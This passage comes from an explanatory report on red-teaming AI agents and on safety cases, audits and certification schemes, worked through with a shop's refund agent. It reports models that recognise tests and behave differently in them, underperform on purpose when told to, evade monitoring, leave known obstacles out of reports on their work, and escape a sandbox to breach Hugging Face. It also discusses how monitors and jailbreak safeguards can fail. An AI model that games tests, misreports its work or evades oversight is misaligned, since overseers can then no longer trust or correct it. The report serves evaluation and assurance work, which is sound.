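This gives (27 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 10%, for agent A and (19.6 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 20%, for agent B.

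The correction also matters for a clean result. If a grader misses half of the real failures, 300 attempts with nothing flagged provide only as much evidence as 150 graded perfectly, and the upper bound doubles from 1% to 2%. The shop could have this problem with leaked data, which two people look for by reading the conversations, but not with refunds, which its payment log records. A clean result includes no known leaks to check the readers against, so the shop would have to plant some to find out how many they miss.

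Human checking works only if the checkers agree on what they are looking for, as two accountants will on whether money left an account. Two psychologists may well disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving user was harmful, and then there is no true rate for the formula to estimate.

### Changes after the test

Even a well-graded test covers only one version of the system, so the shop's scoping sheet calls for a new test whenever the model or its instructions change.

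Changing a system's tools or instructions can change what it is able to do, even if the model stays the same. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and its access to tools. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best setup needed only about 13% as much text processing as an unimproved one to perform equally well. These results measure ability, so they don't show that the model became less safe. But if an agent was too clumsy to carry out a complicated fraud when the red team tested it, better tools might later make it capable of one.

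New models can be much safer than the ones they replace, but an upgrade can also make some behavior worse. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, the refusal rate rose from 59% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% with Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that jailbreak resistance got worse during development and that OpenAI adjusted the models in response. The GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as the earlier Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That change matters to a business that relies on an agent's reports, and a test of the previous model could not have revealed it.

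The shop should therefore apply its retesting rule to new tools as well as to new models and instructions. It can store the attacks from the first test and rerun them automatically, which takes little effort and will catch old weaknesses that have come back. But new features need new attacks. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses, the 300 earlier attempts provide no evidence about that feature. A quick retest with 30 attempts would leave an upper bound of about 10%.

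Retesting after every model update may be difficult. OpenAI published the system card for Astra on 3 September 2026 and the card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Between them, on 7 October, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to two other models. That is three documents in 11 weeks, so even quarterly retesting could miss a version. The October document includes new tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and customers can at least learn from it that something has changed. But OpenAI can't test the shop's payment tool, and the shop won't know to retest it unless it hears about the change. A contract that fixes the model version, or requires notice before it changes, would help more than a larger test.

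Retesting also relies on one version of a system treating all users alike. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers high-risk. A red team that sends hundreds of attacks might be placed in that group, and a clean result would then come from testing stricter safeguards than a first-time attacker would face.

### Models that recognise a test

A system can also do better in a test because the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Models can be good at picking up clues about where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported placing an AI agent in a closed-off test environment and taking steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

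The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from Astra when the model was reasoning at length. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than Astra. thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model that voices more suspicions may not be right more often. But testers can count only the suspicions that leave some trace, so the true figure could be higher than 41.1%.

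A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Models can underperform on purpose when told to, but as of December 2025 AISI had not caught one doing so without being told. Caution about clean results is still justified. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended its safety document to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

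An increase in test awareness from 0% to 41% weakens the evidence much less than an increase from 90% to 100%. As a rough calculation, suppose the refund agent recognises 41% of the 300 test attempts and never misbehaves in those. Only the other 177 are then informative, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If the agent recognises every test, no attempt is informative and there is no upper bound.

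If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, how much this matters depends partly on the kind of failure. A real attack may look just as suspicious to the model as a simulated one, so if suspicion makes an agent careful about paying refunds, it should also be somewhat careful with real thieves. The problem is more serious for failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent exceeding its authority during routine work. Honest customers' requests give the model no reason for suspicion, so it could behave worse with them than it did in testing.

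More realistic tests help, but testers can't be sure they have removed every clue that the system is being tested. The best remedy is to monitor the system in use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI monitors its own internal use of Astra and similar models, including their written reasoning. However, it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. When AISI tried to detect deliberate underperformance in a larger model on a complex task, two kinds of detector became less accurate, possibly because intentional failures were hard to distinguish from genuine mistakes. Help Net Security reports that, after testing Astra, AISI also warned that monitoring and isolation could become less reliable as models improve.

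The shop can avoid some of these difficulties by monitoring what the agent does instead of what it seems to be thinking. If staff compare every payment with the order records each evening, it doesn't matter why the agent paid. After a year with no wrongful refunds, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about three a year. That bound is slightly weaker than the two a year the shop calculated from its red-team test, but it doesn't depend on whether the testers behaved like real thieves or whether the agent recognised them. It still assumes that next year's agent and attackers will resemble this year's.

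Monitoring alerts the shop to a failure only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a wrongful refund, but much less so for a mass leak of customer data.

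## How does red teaming fit into an argument that a system is safe enough?

The shop now has a clean red-team result and could add a nightly check of payments and a payment tool that looks for a matching order. A safety case combines such evidence into a written argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from Britain's Ministry of Defence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the idea comes from safety-critical industries and is much older than AI assistants.

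*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can start.

### A small safety case

A safety case has a claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step, and a record of the doubts that could defeat it. Suppose the shop claims that its expected loss from refunds to thieves is at most $5,000 a year. Its argument is that 200 attacks a year, with a 1% success rate and $2,000 lost per successful attack, give an expected loss of $4,000.

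| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves make no more than 200 attacks a year | The shop's fraud records | The records omit fraud that nobody noticed, and a trick shared online could bring thousands of attacks |
| No more than 1% of attacks succeed | The red team's 300 clean attempts | Thieves may persist for longer than the testers did, or use other tricks |
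| A wrongful refund costs $2,000 | Past refunds | The agent may pay the same refund twice |

The red-team result supports only the second step, and that support depends on premises that a red-team report may not state. The test attacks must resemble real ones and be independent of one another. The agent in use must be the version that the testers attacked, and it must behave as it did in the test. The graders must have noticed any failures. A good safety case states each premise as a claim and gives evidence for it. The shop can use its scoping sheet to show which version was tested and its payment log to establish whether money left the account, but it has no evidence that the testers' tricks resemble those of real thieves.

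A doubt can undermine the argument without showing that its claim is false. If the shop discovers that the copy it tested had a stricter filter than the live agent, the 300 attempts are no longer good evidence that the live agent is safe, though it may still be. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true, and the same rule would suit a safety case.

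The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers who rely on safeguards to prevent misuse.

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control what the system does, those that control who can use it and those that keep the others effective.
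3. Gather evidence, for example from red teaming, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks, and have third parties either collect or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will discover new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

Red teaming belongs to the third step. In the fifth step, the developer still has to decide how much evidence is enough, which is difficult if the red team has reported only an attack success rate.

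### From the red team's effort to expected misuse

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to make that last decision by calculation. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer can't use the simplest safety case, that the assistant is incapable of helping, because capability tests have ruled it out. It has to show instead that the safeguards make misuse take too much effort.

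The red team therefore measures how long it takes to get harmful help from the system. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask, and each tester tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from an assistant without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against hours of effort. The developer combines these curves and extends them to estimate how long a novice would need.

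Account bans would slow the testers down and make the results erratic, so the developer tests the bans separately. The main team keeps its accounts, but the developer adds time to a tester's score whenever the system would have banned their account. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

Clymer and colleagues then estimate the extra harm that the assistant causes, which they call uplift:

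uplift = expected harm with the safeguarded assistant − expected harm with no assistant

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying, and safeguards reduce it by slowing their progress. If a novice would have a 10% chance of success after three months with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another three months, the novice reaches 10% only after six months.

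As an invented example, suppose that 100 novices a year attempt a cyberattack that would do $1 million of damage. The work takes 12 months without AI and three months with an AI assistant that has no safeguards, and anyone who completes it has a 10% chance of success. Finding a jailbreak takes a working day, and the developer blocks each one within 24 hours. Three months contain about 60 working days, so a novice who needs the assistant's help every day must spend about 60 more working days finding jailbreaks, which brings the total to six months. Experts then estimate how many of the 100 would persist for six months.

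| | Time needed | Novices who persist | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 5 | 0.5 | $0.5 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 3 months | 50 | 5 | $5 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 6 months | 20 | 2 | $2 million |

The uplift is $2 million minus $0.5 million, or $1.5 million a year. If the developer has set its risk threshold at $2 million, it can release the assistant. Without safeguards, the uplift would be $4.5 million, and the developer could not release the assistant.

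The conclusion depends most on the red team's estimate of how long it takes to evade the safeguards. The uplift would reach $2 million if that time were only a sixth shorter, at two and a half months instead of three, whereas either the number of attempts or the damage per success would have to be a third higher. This calculation assumes that the 30 novices who give up between the third and sixth months do so at a steady rate, so that 25 are still trying after five and a half months.

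That estimate can also change quickly. If the developer's patches stop working and one jailbreak stays usable for the whole project, the safeguards add a day instead of three months, and the uplift rises to almost $4.5 million. AISI's experts needed only about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in the biology test described earlier. Even if a novice took several times as long, a one-off delay of a few days would hardly deter somebody with a three-month plan. Most of the protection in this example comes from having to find a new jailbreak every day, and a red team that stops after its first success has not measured how hard that is.

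The experts' estimates may still be less accurate than the red team's, because a developer can pay people to look for jailbreaks but cannot run a trial to measure how many would-be criminals give up after five months.

### Keeping the estimate cautious

Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that any errors overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it. Their testers are more skilled than the novices they represent, know at least as much about the safeguards as those novices would, and may attempt the requests in whatever order is easiest. They can also look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on black markets, as a criminal might. Contractors receive a bonus for doing well, and no tester may own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the launch to go ahead.

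Testing continues after release, when far more people will be looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers checked this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their projects. A month would be far too long for an attack that takes a few days, and the researchers do not solve that problem. They also think their approach works badly when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

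Several of the supporting claims rest only on expert assessment, including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the estimates in the uplift model are cautious. The researchers call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that combining many cautious assumptions could lead developers to "cry wolf" and restrict systems that are safe.

The premise that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use has become harder to defend since 2025. The researchers support it partly by suggesting that language models do not appear capable of faking good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. OpenAI has since found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to. A developer could still use the researchers' other argument, that a model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices to do harm, but could no longer assume that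 the first one holds.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls a "north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

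The documentation would cover how developers train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Red teaming belongs mainly to containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends using partly trained versions of the model to attack its sandboxes (the closed environments in which it trains) and every service it could reach from them. This makes sense because the model being contained is the best source of information about its own ability to escape.

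The most unusual part of OpenAI's proposal is a required dissent report. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a member of another team must look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk separately. The team running the training must reply to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a problem that invalidates the case.

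These rules address the failures that let the Hugging Face incident continue, when staff saw warnings but nobody stopped the test. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money when a run stops. Auditors would get enough access to check the case, but in this account they would have no veto. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the proposal would be a large advance if OpenAI carried out all of it, but is unsure it would be enough.

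The guidelines also apply only to training. A sound case for continuing a training run would not show whether the finished model is safe to put in charge of the shop's refunds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also covers the stages after training. It states that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to the public.

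By December OpenAI wanted a similar rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They leave open who would enforce this. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A safety case would give the public little assurance if it relied on a threshold that only the developer could check.

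### Evidence for what red teaming leaves out

**Permission limits** are useful against rare, expensive failures, for which the shop could never run enough tests. One successful attack could leak the whole customer database if the refund agent can read all of it, but a thief would need thousands of successes to do the same damage if the agent can open only the order that a customer has proved is theirs. If the limit holds, it works even against attacks that nobody has thought of, and red teams can help check that it holds. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their sandboxes, and it now thinks that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

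Formal guarantees are stronger still, but cover less. They are mathematical proofs that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never agree to a wrongful refund, but the shop might be able to prove that its payment tool, a small conventional program, never pays without a matching order. That would be better evidence than any number of failed attacks, though the tool would still pay if the matching order were forged.

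Monitoring matters most when the other safeguards have failed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that continuously checks a model's activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

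OpenAI tested its monitoring system by replaying records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, and recorded agents cannot change their tactics to avoid a monitor. A case from September is better evidence because nobody planned it. A model reached the internet through a misconfigured network service, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

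A red team can only imitate real attackers, but the shop can learn about them from its incident records. Near misses are especially useful. If the payment tool blocks five refunds a month that the model had approved, the shop learns how often the model fails, and it loses no money. The records are still a poor guide to kinds of loss that have not happened yet.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, could help support the premise that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. OpenAI's monitoring includes probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, so it doesn't rely entirely on what the model writes about its intentions. Kaur calculated how much weight clean test results carry and suggests doing the same for interpretability findings, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for them.

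### Whether weak evidence adds up

Several weak pieces of evidence may not make a strong case together if one flaw affects them all. Kaur gives the example of a model that detects that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy of behaving well. Every test result then reflects that strategy, so running more tests can't reveal the behavior it conceals.

Suppose an acceptable agent passes every test, while an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, an unsafe agent passes three of them 12.5% of the time. An underwriter who starts from even odds should then put the chance that an agent with three passes is unsafe at 11%.

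Now suppose that 40% of unsafe agents recognise tests and pass them all, while the rest have a one in six chance of passing each. An unsafe agent still has a 50% chance of passing any single test, so each result seems as informative as before. But its chance of passing all three is now 40%, so three passes reduce the underwriter's probability that the agent is unsafe only to 29%, and a hundred more passes would leave it at 29%.

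The objection therefore holds for tests that share a flaw, but not for evidence without that flaw. Suppose the shop adds a year of payment records without a wrongful refund, and an unsafe agent would have had a 50% chance of producing such records whether or not it recognises tests. The probability that the agent is unsafe then falls from 29% to 17%. Although the records are mediocre evidence, they lower this probability more than a hundred extra tests do, because they don't share the tests' flaw.

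Sources of evidence can be less independent than they look. A public benchmark, a red team and an outside auditor may all rely on the same faulty grader. A monitoring system may depend on the sandbox, because an agent that escapes the sandbox and takes over the surrounding computers might be able to alter the monitor's records. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend storing those records so that nobody can change them, which removes one such dependence. Whoever writes a safety case should ask, for each pair of sources, what single fact would make both misleading.

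There is no accepted formula for calculating overall confidence from the evidence in a safety case. Kaur suggests that a safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded what its combined evidence could support. But Kaur has not worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence, and doubts that the idea will work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with judgement.

Permission limits partly avoid this problem because they reduce the damage an unsafe agent can do, so the shop needs less certainty that its agent is safe. For the $2 million data leak, removing the agent's access to other customers' records would probably help more than another round of tests.

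## What do laws, auditors and certificates require?

The shop can decide how much evidence it wants before its agent pays refunds. Regulators and certifiers have to write rules that fit many companies and systems. Their rules tend to require companies to test a system, record the findings and act on them, but rarely set a score it must reach.

### Adversarial testing in EU law

The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which took effect on 2 August 2025, applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These are models so capable or so widely used that their failures could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU. The European Commission says the law presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although this threshold is under review.

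Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing as part of the evaluation, to find and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't use the term "red teaming", but a red-team exercise is an obvious way to comply.

Article 55 doesn't specify how many attacks to make or how skilled the attackers should be, and it allows the provider to use its own staff. It also sets no attack success rate above which a model fails, so a provider doesn't break the law just because its testers find a serious weakness. The provider might break the law if it then ignores the weakness, because it has a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

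The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The EU AI Act requires the authorities to keep what they learn under Article 55 confidential, so an insurer that wants to see the test results will have to ask the provider for them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in more detail how a provider can comply with the Act. CSET notes that the Code is voluntary, but that a provider who follows it is presumed to comply. A provider who uses another method has to convince the Commission that the method is adequate.

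The Code's main addition is outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. This is far more access than the shop's testers had through the chat window, and more than outside evaluators usually get.

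Readers of an external evaluation should check which version each result refers to, because attacks on a version with few safety measures don't show whether the usual safeguards hold.

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as one that has been through the process, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exemption sensibly avoids repeating a full evaluation after a trivial update, but a model can be about as safe as its predecessor overall and still be worse in one respect, as GPT-6.2 Astra was in reporting on its own work. The second is also sensible, because there may not be enough qualified testers, but a provider that starts looking late, or offers terms that few would accept, may find it easy to report that none were available.

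None of this requires the shop to red-team its refund agent. Article 55 binds the company that provides the model, which has never seen the shop's payment tool. If the shop writes "our model complies with the EU AI Act" on its insurance application, the underwriter learns something about the shop's supplier but almost nothing about how the shop handles refunds.

### Grading the audit

A company can make a weak system look strong by choosing which test results to show. If an unsafe agent has a 50% chance of passing a red-team campaign, and its developer commissions five independent campaigns, there is a 97% chance that the agent will pass at least one. The developer can hand over a report from a campaign the agent passed, which may be accurate, and withhold the others. An auditor can discover this only with access to the developer's unpublished records.

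*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers, partly so that readers can tell how far an auditor could check the evidence behind such a report.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Now; it matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI generally |
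| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Greater confidence about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Access deep enough to expose deception | A finding that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

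The auditor's access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It may extend to the model's internals, the training process, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Each can reveal something that attacks on the finished model would miss. The auditor might learn from computing records about a training run that nobody had mentioned, or from an interview that managers overrode a warning, as they did before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. To protect trade secrets, the company could let only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

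*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine the whole company because tests of a single component can mislead. Harm can also come from a model the company never releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products could have missed them.

An assurance level grades the audit, not the system, so an AAL-2 audit could still conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor. If developers began to advertise "AAL-2" as a badge of safety, buyers could easily misread it. Buyers need both the level and the conclusions, and the paper recommends that audit reports give the two together in a standard format. The public might see only a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report.

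It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. This would help when a company withholds unfavourable reports, because an auditor who decides what to measure can ask for the results of every red-teaming campaign. But what counts as good enough would still depend on the auditor or the standard the auditor applies.

### Must a system be tested, and must it pass?

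Companies that want to show buyers a recognised standard have several to choose from, and these differ widely in what they examine.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is guidance on managing risk. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it offers no direct route to certification. A company can claim to follow the framework, but there is no pass-or-fail assessment.

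Companies can be certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. An auditor could ask the shop who approves changes to the refund agent and how the shop handles incidents. The certificate would show that the shop had a sound way of managing its AI, but not that anyone had tried to trick the agent into paying out money.

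AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against it. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) presents AIUC-1 and ISO 42001 as complements, because ISO 42001 covers the organisation and AIUC-1 covers a particular agent. Schellman audits against both standards, so it benefits if clients buy both audits, but the distinction is sound.

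AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements. Six require third-party testing at least once a quarter. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, risks the customer has defined, invented facts and the agent's use of tools. None of the requirements sets a maximum failure rate.

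| Rule or standard | Must somebody attack the system? | Who does the testing? | Must it reach a set score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk | The provider, or testers it hires | No |
| Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, since it is a way to comply with Article 55 | The provider and, unless exempt, independent evaluators | No common score |
| NIST framework | No, because it is voluntary guidance | Whoever the company chooses | No |
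| ISO 42001 | Not to obtain the certificate, which covers the management system | Whoever the company chooses | No |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, at least quarterly | AIUC | None in the published requirements |

A universal score limit, such as 1%, would reward companies that hired weak testers. It would also treat a wrongful refund the same as a mass data leak.

But a company can set its own limit before the test and publish it with the result. In its submission, AIUC similarly suggests that a bank's evidence for a high-risk AI system should include the acceptance criteria, methods, results and limitations of each test. AIUC may well apply its own criteria when deciding whether to issue a certificate. If so, it could improve its standard by stating them, because a buyer who knows only that an agent "passed" cannot tell whether it resisted every attack or nine in ten.

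### The refund agent applies for a certificate

Suppose the shop applies for AIUC-1 certification. Schellman reports that the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

The first step is **scoping**, in which the shop decides which agent to put forward. Companies with several agents usually begin with the riskiest. Zeltser warns that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. The shop could put forward an agent that answers questions about deliveries and leave out the one that pays refunds. Its certificate would be genuine but would not cover its largest risk. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model version, tools and data flows the auditors examined. The shop's scoping sheet already lists most of these.

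AIUC's staff then compare the shop's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements, though the detailed controls depend on what the agent can do. Many of the requirements have little to do with red teaming. For example, the shop has to state how it uses customers' data and plan what to do if the agent causes a serious loss.

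AIUC illustrates its approach with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The agent should be able to use only approved tools, within set limits. As evidence, a company seeking the certificate would show how its software authorises each use of a tool, what limits it places on transactions and what records it keeps. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so a company can be certified without it.

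The shop's payment tool already checks for a matching order, and its payment log records every transaction. If the tool doesn't limit the size or number of refunds, AIUC would probably identify that as a gap. In the next stage, **repair**, AIUC's staff help the shop fill such gaps. A limit of $500 per refund would reduce the damage from a successful attack, whether or not it made one less likely.

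**Adversarial testing** follows the repairs. AIUC attacks the agent to check for prompt injection, leaks, unsafe use of tools, harmful replies and invented facts. For the refund agent, the most important test is whether AIUC can make it take unauthorised actions, open restricted records or make decisions outside its role. Sensiba, another audit firm, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification Services* that the certification combines such tests with an independent evaluation. It says elsewhere that an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

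ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests, far more than the shop's 300 attempts, but its tests were spread across 14 risk categories. Divided evenly, that is about 417 per category. If all 417 were clean and independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.7% on the failure rate in each category, compared with 1% for the shop. If many of the prompts were variations on a few ideas, the bound would be higher.

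The tests also differ in kind. A check for invented facts may use an ordinary question from an honest customer, which makes it a performance evaluation. The standard's controls suggest ToxiGen, a public benchmark for toxic language, as one guide to testing for harmful outputs, but a fixed benchmark is a poor substitute for an attacker who adapts. An underwriter should ask for the number of attempts and failures in each category, and count a test as red teaming only if someone played an adversary.

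If the agent fails some of the tests, the standard's controls call for the company to assign someone to each problem, set deadlines by severity and track the repairs. The agent can therefore still earn a certificate later. These repairs are hard to verify directly, though, because an agent that now blocks one attack may still fail against a paraphrase of it.

**An independent auditor** then examines evidence that the shop's controls exist and work, including, according to Sensiba, the agent's production code, configuration and logs. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards company BSI, describes a similar combination of adversarial tests and a structured audit, with BSI auditing the operational controls. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which reviews the material and issues the certificate.

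Reviewing production code has an advantage over testing through a chat window. If the shop tells the auditor that its payment tool refuses any refund without a matching order, the auditor can read the code for that check. The auditor would still have to attack the tool to learn whether a forged order would get through.

### Quarterly retests and what happens between them

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page about the customer service agent made by the software company Intercom, states that the certificate lasts 12 months and that the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. Quarterly testing is better than annual testing because models change often. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

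The shop might change its agent a week after a retest. Under the standard, it has to decide in advance which changes need formal approval, such as a new model or the removal of a safeguard, and test those changes internally before deployment. But outsiders might not test the new version for almost three months. At 200 attacks a year, the agent would face about 50 in that time, and the only evidence about how it would respond would come from the shop's own tests.

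The standard also gives a 10% change in evaluation performance as an example of a change that needs approval. That threshold would be too coarse for rare failures. If an update to the instructions raised the attack success rate from zero to 5%, the agent's overall score might barely change, but the shop could expect ten successful attacks a year. The shop would do better to set a separate, much lower threshold for wrongful refunds.

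In its submission, AIUC gives banks a longer list of events that should prompt a fresh assessment of the affected parts, including serious incidents, new threats, and changes to permissions, data sources, memory, connected systems and the number or type of customers. The shop could adopt the same list and rerun only the relevant tests when something changes, as long as it can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

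### What the certificate leaves out

Two agents with the same certificate may have different safeguards, because several of the requirements are optional. The optional ones include flagging high-risk outputs for human review, letting users stop or redirect the agent, and running a quality management system.

Some requirements can also be met with documents instead of demonstrations. Zeltser is concerned about the standard's sections on safety and society, where judgement matters more and paperwork alone can sometimes be enough. In the July 2026 release, this concern seems stronger for the society section, where both requirements, on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, allow a company to "implement or document" guardrails. The safety section has three requirements for outside testing, although a buyer should still ask what the testers did.

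The certificate provides little information about the company that developed the underlying model. The shop has to check its supplier's security and data handling, but no AIUC-1 auditor visits the supplier to learn how it trained the model or whether anyone ignored a warning. That would take the kind of company-wide audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. Conversely, assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under control, as AIUC makes clear.

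AIUC distinguishes certification, which normally shows that something meets stated criteria, from assurance about a specific deployment, and says that neither guarantees an agent is safe. In its refund example, the financial institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and neither the assessor nor the tool's supplier can make that decision for it. The shop likewise has to decide for itself whether to launch, though the certificate may help to show that it took precautions if a gang empties its account.

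### One company, many roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. It also helps applicants fix their agents before it tests them. Schellman and the other auditors review the evidence and write the reports.

AIUC argues that combining these roles solves a problem of trust. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview published by the law firm Orrick, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says the certificate and the insurance can both help reassure a customer who has doubts about a vendor's agent. He also points to the role insurers have played in effective standards in the past. Fortune (2025) reports that he drew a comparison with car insurance, where owners may get better rates for having airbags and anti-lock brakes. An insurer learns from claims which safeguards prevent losses,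 and a company that both insures agents and writes the standard could quickly add those lessons to the next version, while separate organisations might take years.

AIUC answers the charge of a conflict of interest by arguing that bad certificates would cost it money. If it certified and then insured a weak agent, it would face the resulting claims.

Zeltser considers the combination the most important question about the standard, and compares it to the position of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid those agencies to rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC likewise earns money when vendors want certificates, and it would have few customers if few vendors could meet the standard.

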